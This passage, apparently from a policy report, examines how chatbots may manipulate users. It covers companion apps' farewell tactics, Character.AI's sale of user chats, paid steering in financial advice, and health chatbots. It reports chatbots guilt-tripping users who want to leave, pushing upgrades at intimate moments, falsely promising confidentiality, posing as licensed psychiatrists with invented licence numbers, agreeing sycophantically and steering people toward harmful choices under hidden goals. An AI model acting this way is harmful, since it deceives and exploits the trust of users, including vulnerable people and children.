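The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they answered politely. One person asked, "Are you threatening me?" Much of what the study counts as engagement after the cruder tactics was therefore people saying goodbye again, which is worth little to an advertiser. After the hint, by contrast, everyone in that part of the sample wanted to know what Jessie had to say.

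In the last experiment, holding the user back, claiming to need her and pressing her for an answer all made people want to leave the app more. The hint and "You're leaving already?" did not. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop those three tactics but not the hint, which keeps people longest. However, participants read only one exchange, and someone who hears about "one more thing" every night may get tired of it.

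The middle experiment matters most for the question of attachment. It gave 1,160 people either 5 or 15 minutes with the chatbot before the goodbye, and the hint worked equally well in both cases. Hardly anyone becomes attached to a chatbot in five minutes. So the experiments show that a companion can exploit curiosity and good manners, but not what it could do to someone who has confided in it every night for a year. Guilt may affect that person much more than it affected Jessie's visitors, because people usually feel guilt in close relationships, as De Freitas and colleagues point out.

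The experiments measured time, messages and words, but not spending or any later decision. Some replies in the audit resemble the pleading that FTC staff had warned about, but the simulated users were ending a conversation, not cancelling a subscription.

### Paying, confiding and taking advice

The most direct allegation about purchases concerns Replika, one of the oldest companion apps. In January 2025, three American advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate it. They alleged that Replika used misleading advertising and encouraged emotional dependence. They also alleged that its chatbots brought up the paid version at emotionally or sexually charged moments and sent blurred "romantic" pictures that led to an offer to upgrade.

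If the complaint is accurate, the company was using attachment to sell. But a complaint does not prove its allegations, and this one cannot show how many people paid who would not otherwise have done so. A company could find out by moving the offer to a neutral moment for a random half of its users and comparing sales, refunds and cancellations between the two halves.

Users do become attached to companion chatbots. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app in early 2023, users described something like grief, according to earlier research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. Replika later let existing users return to the older version. The episode shows how much power a company has over users who love its product, because it can change a companion's personality overnight or charge more to keep it the same.

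Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, Replika's developer, €5 million in 2025. Two years earlier, it had ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and pointed to the risks for children and emotionally fragile people. The fine was for breaches of privacy law, including using people's data without a proper legal basis and having no effective age check. It therefore provides little evidence about whether Replika manipulated anyone.

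De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people revealed more to humanlike machines, trusted them more and complied more readily with their requests. One was about customer-service chatbots and another was about a self-driving car, so this evidence supports the general idea but does not show how strong the effect is in a companion app.

When users asked whether their conversations were private, Character.AI's chatbot told them that it was "a safe, confidential space", according to the Justice Department filing that Smalley describes. But the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer users' personal information if the company was sold. Users who believed the chatbot could have revealed things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. The ordinary ban on deception seems well suited to this case.

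Reliance on a companion's advice is the hardest step to study. In Sabour's experiment, a chatbot with a hidden goal moved many people towards harmful choices about emotional problems, but the participants had only just met it. A better test would have a companion randomly recommend one of two equally good products to new and long-standing users. If attachment makes people easier to steer, the long-standing users should follow the recommendation more often. The test would still need to account for dropout, since people who distrust a companion tend to leave early.

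### What companions do for lonely people

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), also led by De Freitas, is among the best evidence in favour of these products. Talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching online videos did not help. In one study, people chatted for 15 minutes a day for a week, and the benefit lasted throughout. Feeling heard explained much of the reduction in loneliness.

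*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. Thirty said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, but a regulator who wanted to shut such apps down would have to take those thirty people seriously.

Results over a longer period are less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. Heavy use may have caused this, or lonely people may have chatted more. ChatGPT is also not sold as a companion, so the findings may not apply to companion chatbots.

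Companion chatbots could relieve loneliness over a week and create dependence over a year, even in the same person. The benefits are a good argument against banning companions, but they don't justify manipulative farewells, because nothing in the loneliness research suggests that people feel better when a chatbot makes it hard to leave. An app could keep the helpful conversation and end it with a plain goodbye, as Flourish did.

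### Character.AI and its young users

The most serious allegations about attachment concern children. Character.AI lets people talk to characters that other users created. In 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide, sued the company. They alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. At least seven families have sued over suicides or mental-health harms, according to Smalley. Harrison Dupré (2026) noted in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company settled several of these lawsuits early in 2026. No court decided what the chatbots had caused in those cases.

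After the first lawsuit, several states began to investigate. They identified "potential" violations of consumer-protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists allegations that chatbots posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexual and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. Parents are less likely to notice that something is wrong if their child hides the conversations.

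In 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company called its measures "more conservative than our peers", Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The states replied that the limits were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them, which soon became a practical risk.

### Private conversations for sale

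Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It wanted to sell nearly everything it owned, as far as possible "free and clear" of other people's claims, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then receive what users had told the chatbots without taking on the company's debts to people it had harmed.

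Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to protect children and private conversations. In November, a group of 42 formally objected to the proposed terms. The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). Users had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, some of them to characters posing as therapists. The sale also included profiles, IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

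The attorneys general said that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the data. They also quoted the policy's promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the policy "ambiguous", because elsewhere it allowed a transfer if the company changed ownership. Smalley reports that Character.AI updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

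The first known bidder for the app and its user data was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company one day old when Character.AI chose its offer as the opening bid. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge required disclosure, and the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The Justice Department's office and a court-appointed privacy ombudsman then dropped their objections to the bidder's role, according to Giella, but the states did not drop theirs.

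Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That comes to roughly $1.50 per American account for the brand, the app, the AI models and the conversations. Disney separately bid $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property.

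In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied selling data to a data buyer. It said that the new owner would keep the app running, that users needed their chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts would change hands. The last promise protects only children whose age the company knows. The account of a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult would still be transferred. The outcome was still open at the end of the first week of December, as the court was due to consider the sale on the 7th and 8th.

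Even if the sale excludes the children's chats, the buyer may still receive a model that learned from them. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had any right to the data.

There is no evidence that Smirks and Pangs plans to use old conversations to steer anyone. But a record of what somebody fears, wants and is ashamed of would be very useful to a company that wanted to do so. The chatbot's users revealed these things to a character they liked, and had no say in who would own the record next.

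### What the FTC asked seven companies

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which makes Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. The agency used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, how they test for harm, especially to children, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

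The companies' internal tests could show whether they knew that clingy replies kept people online, and sales records could show whether users were more likely to upgrade after an intimate conversation. But the orders did not go to Replika, Chai, Talkie or PolyBuzz, so the study may not cover the two apps with the highest rates of manipulative farewells. As of June 2026, the FTC had not published the study.

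## Decisions about money

Harm from steering should be easiest to prove in finance, where the loss from a bad decision can usually be measured in money. Professional financial advisers also already have legal duties to their clients, although these vary by product.

### Who profits from a bad choice

When someone takes out an overpriced loan, the lender earns the fees and interest, and the website or chatbot that referred the borrower may also be paid. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) describes how lenders pay comparison sites a "bounty" for each click, application or sale. They also pay lead generators, which collect and sell would-be borrowers' details. Lenders often bid against each other for the best placement. A lender with high charges can afford a high bid, so an auction may put the most expensive loans at the top.

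The terms of a deal can also change the advice from one day to the next. In one of the circular's examples, a lender pays only if a site delivers at least 1,000 applications in 14 days. A site that is still short on day 13 has a reason to send everyone to that lender.

Credit-card companies pay for new customers in much the same way, and earn the most from people who carry a balance. A bank can profit from savings accounts because customers don't switch. Someone who keeps $10,000 in an account paying 0.5%, when other accounts pay 4%, gives up $350 a year.

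Investment funds usually deduct their fees from the money invested. A 1% annual charge on $50,000 is $500, compared with $50 for a fund that charges 0.1%.

Disputes differ from the other three decisions because a chatbot can harm customers just by being unhelpful, without a seller sponsoring anything. If a customer gives up, the bank keeps a fee it should have refunded, or a debt collector gets money the person never owed. Delay alone can cause these losses, since US law generally gives a credit-card customer 60 days from the first bill showing an error to dispute it in writing.

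### Customers stuck with a bank's chatbot

The best-known official evidence from real customers, the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (June 2023), is about disputes and other everyday problems. It reported that the ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots. An estimated 98 million people, about 37% of the population, had dealt with one in 2022.

The study quoted complaints from people who could not get past the chatbot, a problem the CFPB called "doom loops". One person had received a demand for a debt they denied owing. The collector's chat feature kept telling them to log in, but they had no account. Another had a credit-card payment due that day and could not reach anyone to take it. "I am being sent in an endless loop with no way out", wrote the customer, who expected a late fee and a mark on a good credit record.

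A third customer was told twice, a week apart, that a dispute would be opened, but nothing appeared in the account either time. The complaint refers to "agents", and the study criticised employees following scripts as well as software, so this customer may have been chatting with human staff.

These complaints show that the problem existed but not how common it was, since the study gave no count. The eight quoted complaints are also old, dating from June 2020 to January 2023, when much of the industry still relied on chatbots that picked from preset replies. A modern language model would probably understand the person who had no account, but it might still not put her through to a human, because the bank saves money each time it doesn't. The study cited an estimate of $0.70 saved per conversation.

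The CFPB's evidence on wrong answers was weaker still. It relied on tests of general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and quoted no bank customer who had lost money by believing a false answer. It also suggested that automated systems may be less likely to waive fees or negotiate, but its source was a news article about software that sets rents.

None of the quoted customers said a chatbot had pushed a product on them, but the study warned that a bank might spend its money on making the chatbot better at promoting products and neglect the features that solve problems. Customers can't easily punish a bank for this, because they discover how bad the help is only after they have opened an account, and they don't choose their mortgage servicer or credit-reporting company.

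California has since passed a law against the loops. From 1 January 2027, businesses there must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### How good the advice is

A chatbot without a sponsor can give decent investment advice. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (2025), Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues asked 32 language models to build portfolios for 64 invented investors, who differed in country, appetite for risk and other traits. The portfolios generally suited the investors, and their past performance was about as good as that of professionally managed ones. Past performance may overstate the models' skill, however, because their training text can include news of which investments did well.

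*Biased Echoes* (Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann, 2025) is less favourable. Across four studies, the models' portfolios were riskier than a broad market benchmark, concentrated on particular countries and industries, followed recent trends and had higher fees. The two papers are compatible, since professional managers make some of the same mistakes. For someone whose alternative is a cheap index fund, the comparison with the benchmark matters more.

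AI tools make simpler errors on everyday questions about money. When the British consumer group Which? tested AI tools in 2025, it asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The limit was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot corrected the figure. When asked about claiming a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms that charge for the service as well as to the free government service. Nothing suggests that those firms paid for the links.

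Crosman (2026), in *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks*, reported that in conversations about small-business banking, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury, a financial technology company, far more often than licensed financial institutions. This may be because Mercury is a good choice for many small firms, or because people write about it more online. The pattern alone can't show whether money was involved.

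All of these tests used questions written by researchers or reviewers, so they measure the advice, not its effects on people who took it. In the investment experiments with covert goals, people did change their plans, but mostly with imaginary money.

Documented losses are few and small. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$650.88 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The case involved an error rather than manipulation. No court or regulator appears to have found that a chatbot's paid recommendation cost a borrower or saver money.

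The lack of cases is weak evidence that steering is rare, because someone who took the second-best loan on a chatbot's advice has no reason to suspect anything and would need the company's payment records to find out. A customer stuck in a loop with a chatbot, by contrast, knows it and complains.

### New York asks who pays

In the week of 30 November 2026, New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, issued a request for information about AI agents that deal with consumers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request covers financial firms, AI developers and other financial technology companies. The questions concern the agents' uses, benefits and risks, the data they use and learn from, the controls on what they do, and cybersecurity.

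The department already knows that consumers use agents to find products, compare prices and cancel subscriptions, and that financial institutions use them to give personalised advice. PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026) adds that the regulators want to know who is paying for the credit card and bank account recommendations that assistants are beginning to make.

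Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, said responses to the request would inform future policy. Pizzolato (2026) reported in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* that Asrow had already spoken in June about maintaining long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows. The request contains no accusations and has not yet produced any findings.

The department would learn much more from a list of what each bank or card company pays per customer and how often the assistant recommends it than from general descriptions of business models.

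### What a human adviser owes

A human who recommended a fund because it paid him would be legally accountable. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, investment advisers are fiduciaries who must give advice in the client's best interest and either remove their conflicts of interest or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Brokers, who are paid for transactions, have a somewhat lighter duty. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has forbidden them to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when they recommend a security, but they generally don't have to monitor the investment afterwards.

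These duties also apply to automated advice. Charles Schwab's automated investment service, which was not a chatbot, charged no advisory fee but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, from which Schwab earned interest. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Schwab had not told clients that, in most market conditions, the cash would leave them with less money for the same risk. Three Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

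No court appears to have decided whether a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot owes such duties. The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the publisher of an investment newsletter did not need to register, because every subscriber got the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that tells a 58-year-old what to do with her $200,000 gives much more personal advice, but its company can argue that it sells a general tool and isn't in the business of investment advice.

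In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have made brokers and advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would not have covered a chatbot company that was neither a broker nor an adviser.

Outside securities, the duties are patchy. Federal rules forbid mortgage brokers from steering borrowers to a loan because it pays the broker more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. No comparable federal rule covers someone who recommends a credit card or a payday loan. The law therefore regulates advice to people who have savings or are buying a home more strictly than advice to people short of cash, whose main federal protection against steering is the ban on abusive practices.

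### What became of the CFPB's guidance

The CFPB's 2024 circular explained how that ban applied to paid steering and mentioned chatbots by name. It targeted firms that let people believe a recommendation served their interests when a payment had shaped it. It did not target banner ads that were clearly separate from the results.

On 12 May 2025, the agency withdrew the circular and 66 other documents. They included its policy statement on abusive practices, according to Cooley's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents in Shift From Nonbinding Policymaking* (2025). In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency said it would now issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. This change of policy affects the chatbot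 study less because the study never imposed obligations.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, says in its summary of the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents it withdrew. This slightly overstates the case, since the notice says that the guidance was inconsistent with the statutes in many instances. However, the example it gives is an opinion about fees for account information, which is unrelated to steering.

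Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) counted at least 33 guidance documents still in place, including one on credit-card rewards. More importantly, the statute has not changed, and both state attorneys general and the CFPB can enforce it.

The wording may change. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026) reports that the CFPB is considering a rule to clarify the terms "unfair", "deceptive" and "abusive", with a first step planned for November 2026. Its acting director, Russell Vought, has also asked Congress to define the terms better, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Vought calls for more CFPB oversight, says open banking proposal coming soon* (2026).

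The CFPB is likely to detect less consumer harm and publish less about it. NCLC's *Trump Administration Concocts New Plan to Disable CFPB* describes a proposal to cut the agency to about 550 positions, less than a third of its staff when President Trump took office. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the agency will stop publishing customers' own accounts of what went wrong. The 2023 study took its quotations from those accounts, so outsiders could no longer repeat that part of it with new complaints.

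### A loan for the rent

Suppose a woman is $400 short of her rent, which is due on Friday. She uses a budgeting app whose chatbot promises to "put you first" and already has her income and bills on file. When she asks what to do, the chatbot replies that it has found her best match, a lender that can pay out today. It doesn't mention that the lender pays the app $50 for each new borrower.

The case is invented. In test prompts, many models promoted payday lenders to people in her position, but there is no evidence of how often real budgeting apps do so.

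The lender charges $15 for every $100, so she pays $60 to borrow $400 for 14 days. As an annual rate, that is

(60 ÷ 400) × (365 ÷ 14) ≈ 3.91, or 391%.

If she cannot repay after two weeks, she can pay the $60 and renew the loan for another two. After eight weeks, she has paid $240 in fees and still owes the $400.

She may have had cheaper options. Some federal credit unions make small loans at no more than 28% a year plus an application fee of up to $20, so borrowing $400 for a month would cost up to about $29, compared with $120 over four weeks for the payday loan. The credit union might not have approved her by Friday, but her landlord might have waited a week without charging her.

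Everything the chatbot told her about the lender may be true, so a deception claim would have to rest on the words "best match" and the undisclosed payment. An abusiveness claim would depend instead on whether the firm took unreasonable advantage of her reasonable reliance on it to act in her interests.

The firm must first fall under the statute, which applies to companies that offer a consumer financial product or service. The CFPB took the view that comparison tools may be arranging credit or giving financial advice. A budgeting app that recommends a lender after looking at someone's bills fits that description well.

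Her reliance also has to be reasonable. The circular pointed to firms that promise to put consumers first, or that ask about a person's circumstances and then offer a "match", and this app did both. Reliance on a lender's own chatbot would be harder to justify, since most people know that a lender wants to lend.

The app also has to have taken unreasonable advantage of her trust. The $50 alone doesn't prove this, and the CFPB was less concerned about firms that accept payments but ignore them when choosing what to recommend. The case is strong if the chatbot would have suggested the credit union or a call to the landlord without the $50. If it would have recommended the same lender anyway, the advice may just have been bad.

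The firm could not escape liability just by showing that nobody told the chatbot to favour the lender, because the clause on reliance does not mention intent. If the preference came from training, the firm would still be profiting from her trust.

A notice that the app "may earn a commission" would help the firm more, because it makes her reliance look less reasonable. But the statute doesn't make disclosure a complete defence, and someone who needs $400 by Friday may have little use for the warning. Consumer Finance Monitor notes that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough under the FTC's separate proposal on deception.

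The CFPB has made a similar argument against a company without a chatbot. In a 2016 complaint, it accused D & D Marketing, which passed on people's loan applications, of unfair and abusive practices because it sold the applications mainly according to what lenders would pay. The allegations concerned real borrowers and predate the withdrawn circular.

The case would be harder if the woman had asked a general-purpose assistant. The company could say that its assistant is a tool for recipes and homework, and that it offers no financial service and never promised to look after her money. If the lender's ad had appeared in a labelled box below a reply that the lender's payment had not influenced, even the CFPB's circular would not have treated it as steering.

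## Decisions about health

A man comes home from a long flight with a sore, swollen calf and asks a chatbot about it. He may have a blood clot, which could kill him if it travels to his lungs. The chatbot might claim to be a doctor, so he takes its guess for a medical opinion. It might recommend a circulation supplement whose maker pays the chatbot's company. Or it might agree with his theory that he has pulled a muscle, which could lead him to wait another week before getting medical care.

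The paid recommendation is manipulation by the company if the company hides the payment, because someone arranged it and the man has no way to take it into account. Posing as a doctor and agreeing too easily may be plain errors by the chatbot. A language model can pose as a doctor because it learned from text that includes many doctors, and it can agree too readily because people rated agreeable answers highly during training. Both errors become manipulation when a company knows about them and leaves them uncorrected because users stay longer or pay more.

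### Characters with medical licences

The Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups complained to the FTC, and to attorneys general and licensing boards in every state, about "therapist" characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They alleged that the characters impersonated licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. According to TechSpot, users had exchanged 46 million messages with one Character.AI character that called itself a licensed therapist. That figure indicates heavy use but doesn't measure how many people believed the claim.

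Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026. An investigator from the state's licensing agency had opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania sues AI company*. One was Emilie, whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient" (Michigan Public, 2026). The state alleges that Emilie claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number. When the investigator asked whether it could assess someone for antidepressants, the chatbot replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor", according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*.

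Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act forbids anyone without a licence to pose as a licensed medical professional, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration is seeking an injunction to stop the chatbot characters from doing so. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the act's rule that the state need not show an injury to any individual.

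Character.AI presents its characters as fictional, and many users surely treat them that way. Someone who asks a psychiatrist character for a licence number may only be playing along. But a worried patient would ask the same question to find out whether the psychiatrist is real, and a made-up number would mislead them. The company could keep its fictional characters and still block them from claiming to be licensed.

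It is less clear whether this is manipulation by the company. Users can write their own characters, and the model may have made up the licence number, so perhaps nobody at Character.AI intended the character or the number. However, the federation's complaint had been public for almost a year when Pennsylvania sued, so ignorance is a poor excuse if the allegations are true. The problem also extends beyond one company. In June 2026, reporters at Spotlight PA got chatbots on five websites to claim a Pennsylvania medical licence (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI*). Because the reporters prompted the chatbots, their test shows that such claims are easy to get but doesn't measure how often patients encounter them.

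### State laws on titles and on AI therapy

Some states only bar chatbots from using professional titles, while others also forbid them from providing therapy. Utah allows AI therapy but regulates how companies sell it.

| State | What the law forbids | Can a chatbot offer therapy? | Largest fine per violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Using protected health titles, or implying that a licensed human is answering | This law does not stop it | Depends on the older law for each title |
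| Nevada | Claiming that an AI can give professional mental-health care, or offering one programmed to give it | No | $15,000 |
| Illinois | Providing or advertising therapy that no licensed person conducts | No | $10,000 |
| Utah | Selling users' health data, hiding sponsorship, targeting ads with what users say | Yes, if it discloses that it is an AI | $2,500 |

California already banned unlicensed people from using titles such as "psychologist". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce those bans against companies that develop or deploy an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or in how it works. Each use counts as a separate violation, and the law covers every licensed health profession. According to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*, the board may examine chatbots as well as websites and advertising.

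The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids a company to describe its AI as a therapist, psychiatrist or doctor, or to "knowingly cause or program" the AI to describe itself that way. The word "knowingly" could matter a great deal for a character like Emilie, because the company might argue that a user wrote the profile and the model generated the rest. California's law doesn't include that word, so it probably applies more easily to credentials that a model makes up. Nevada also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide what would count as professional mental-health care if a person provided it. That ban doesn't seem to cover a general-purpose assistant that someone uses as a therapist.

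The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* requires a licensed professional to conduct any therapy that a company offers to the public. Therapists may use AI for paperwork, scheduling and preparing notes, but they may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, detect clients' emotions or make therapeutic decisions by itself. The act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. An assistant that consoles someone after a divorce is therefore probably legal, but an app that produces the same sentences is not if it is called an "AI therapist".

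Five more states followed in 2026. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada. Some of these laws are narrower than a ban. Tennessee's is about AI systems that pose as qualified professionals, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* restricts how licensed therapists use AI, but for everyone else it mainly forbids certain claims. A company may not say or imply that its AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist, or promise confidentiality in terms that would make a reasonable user expect the protection a therapist gives. The confidentiality rule could apply to a chatbot that calls itself "a safe, confidential space", as Character.AI's reportedly did.

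Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that the ban may deny Nevada residents a safe and effective treatment. Illinois officials wanted their ban to protect therapists' jobs as well as patients, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), an announcement by the state regulator, IDFPR. Title rules like California's keep AI therapy available, but they don't address the advice itself. An honest label would not have made the Character.AI chatbots that encouraged testers to cut their antidepressant dose any less dangerous.

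### Who pays for the answer

In the experiment with invented supplements, a chatbot with a hidden goal did little better than a page of enthusiastic reviews. OpenAI's rules let approved health insurers and supplement sellers advertise beside ChatGPT's answers. Neither the experiment nor the rules show that a payment has changed what a chatbot told anyone about their health.

Drug company money has already shaped medical advice given by simpler software. In January 2020 Practice Fusion, an American company that made electronic health records for doctors' offices, agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Justice Department. It had taken nearly $1 million from an opioid maker and in return built an alert that prompted doctors treating pain to consider long-acting opioids. The doctors were trained to judge such advice, but they had no reason to think that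 a drug company had paid for it. A patient who asks a chatbot about back pain has no warning of such payments either, and lacks the doctors' training.

A similar temptation exists in insurance. In May 2025, the Justice Department accused Aetna, Elevance and Humana of paying brokers hundreds of millions of dollars in kickbacks to steer older and disabled people into their Medicare plans. The insurers denied it, and the case concerns brokers, not chatbots. But a chatbot that compares plans does much of a broker's job, and the alleged payments, if they were made, suggest how much its recommendations could be worth to an insurer.

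Both cases relied on a federal law against kickbacks, which covers goods and services that government health programmes pay for. People generally buy vitamins and sleep remedies with their own money, so that law would rarely apply to a chatbot company paid to recommend them. Buyers are also poor judges of whether these products work. Most colds, sore backs and spells of poor sleep improve without treatment, and people credit whatever they took last. Buyers can sincerely praise a useless supplement and may never learn that they wasted their money.

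Utah has rules for this problem, but only for mental-health chatbots. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) allows a chatbot to advertise a specific product in a conversation only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship or other deal behind it. The company also may not use what a user types to decide which product to advertise or how to present it. For example, if a user writes that she has not slept for a week, the company may not use that to show her an ad for a sleep aid, even a labeled one.

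The rules have two gaps. A company may use a conversation to decide whether to show an ad for its own chatbot, so it could offer the paid version just after a user breaks down, as long as it does not tailor the ad's wording to that user. The advertising section also does not prevent a chatbot from recommending a particular licensed professional, and it makes no exception for a therapist who pays for referrals, which may leave room for undisclosed commissions.

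Utah's law also lets a company defend itself against a claim if it has documented how it built the chatbot and has a suitable written policy, according to Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health*. Among other things, the policy must involve a licensed therapist in development and put users' safety ahead of engagement figures. This gives the company a legal reason to record what it trained the chatbot to pursue, which outsiders otherwise seldom learn.

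### Agreeing with the patient

Patients often have a theory about what is wrong with them, and a sycophantic chatbot may agree with it. *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* (Loring, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that found chatbots' replies were 49% more sycophantic than people's. Users nonetheless preferred and trusted the sycophantic replies. The study dealt with personal conflicts, and a second opinion on a conflict is easier to get than a medical scan.

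The same tendency can lead a model to contradict medical facts it has learned. In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Shan Chen and colleagues asked five models to write notes warning people against a brand-name drug and telling them to take the generic version instead. Both versions are the same drug, and the models could match the brand and generic names, but the GPT models wrote the misleading note every time.

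The Florida pastor suing OpenAI over blood clots in his lungs also alleges that ChatGPT often combined medical advice with spiritual guidance, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A chatbot that matches a pastor's religious language may also seem to share his judgement. But even if his claims are true, the advice may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to pleasing him.

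Chatbots commonly make ordinary mistakes when they answer medical questions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians assessed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients, 888 answers in all. The share of answers with problems ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Meta's Llama, and the share that were unsafe ranged from 5% to 13%. The study examined only the answers, not how patients used them, and a patient can ignore a bad answer or misread a good one. Newer models have since replaced all four.

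### Trials with people

In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how people use chatbots' medical answers. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

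When the researchers gave the situations directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people without a chatbot. Participants often left out details and sometimes missed the chatbot's correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and later ones may ask better questions. No one was trying to manipulate the participants, so most of the failure lay in the conversation. A chatbot's high score on a medical exam is therefore a poor guide to whether it will help someone decide what to do about a symptom.

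Better design can improve that conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app. Some got a plain chatbot, and others got one of two versions that guided them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about as safe. People who had them more often felt prepared and knew what they wanted to ask. Participants answered right after chatting, so the results show their confidence before the appointment, not better treatment after it. Even so, a chatbot used this way points people toward a doctor rather than encouraging them to delay care.

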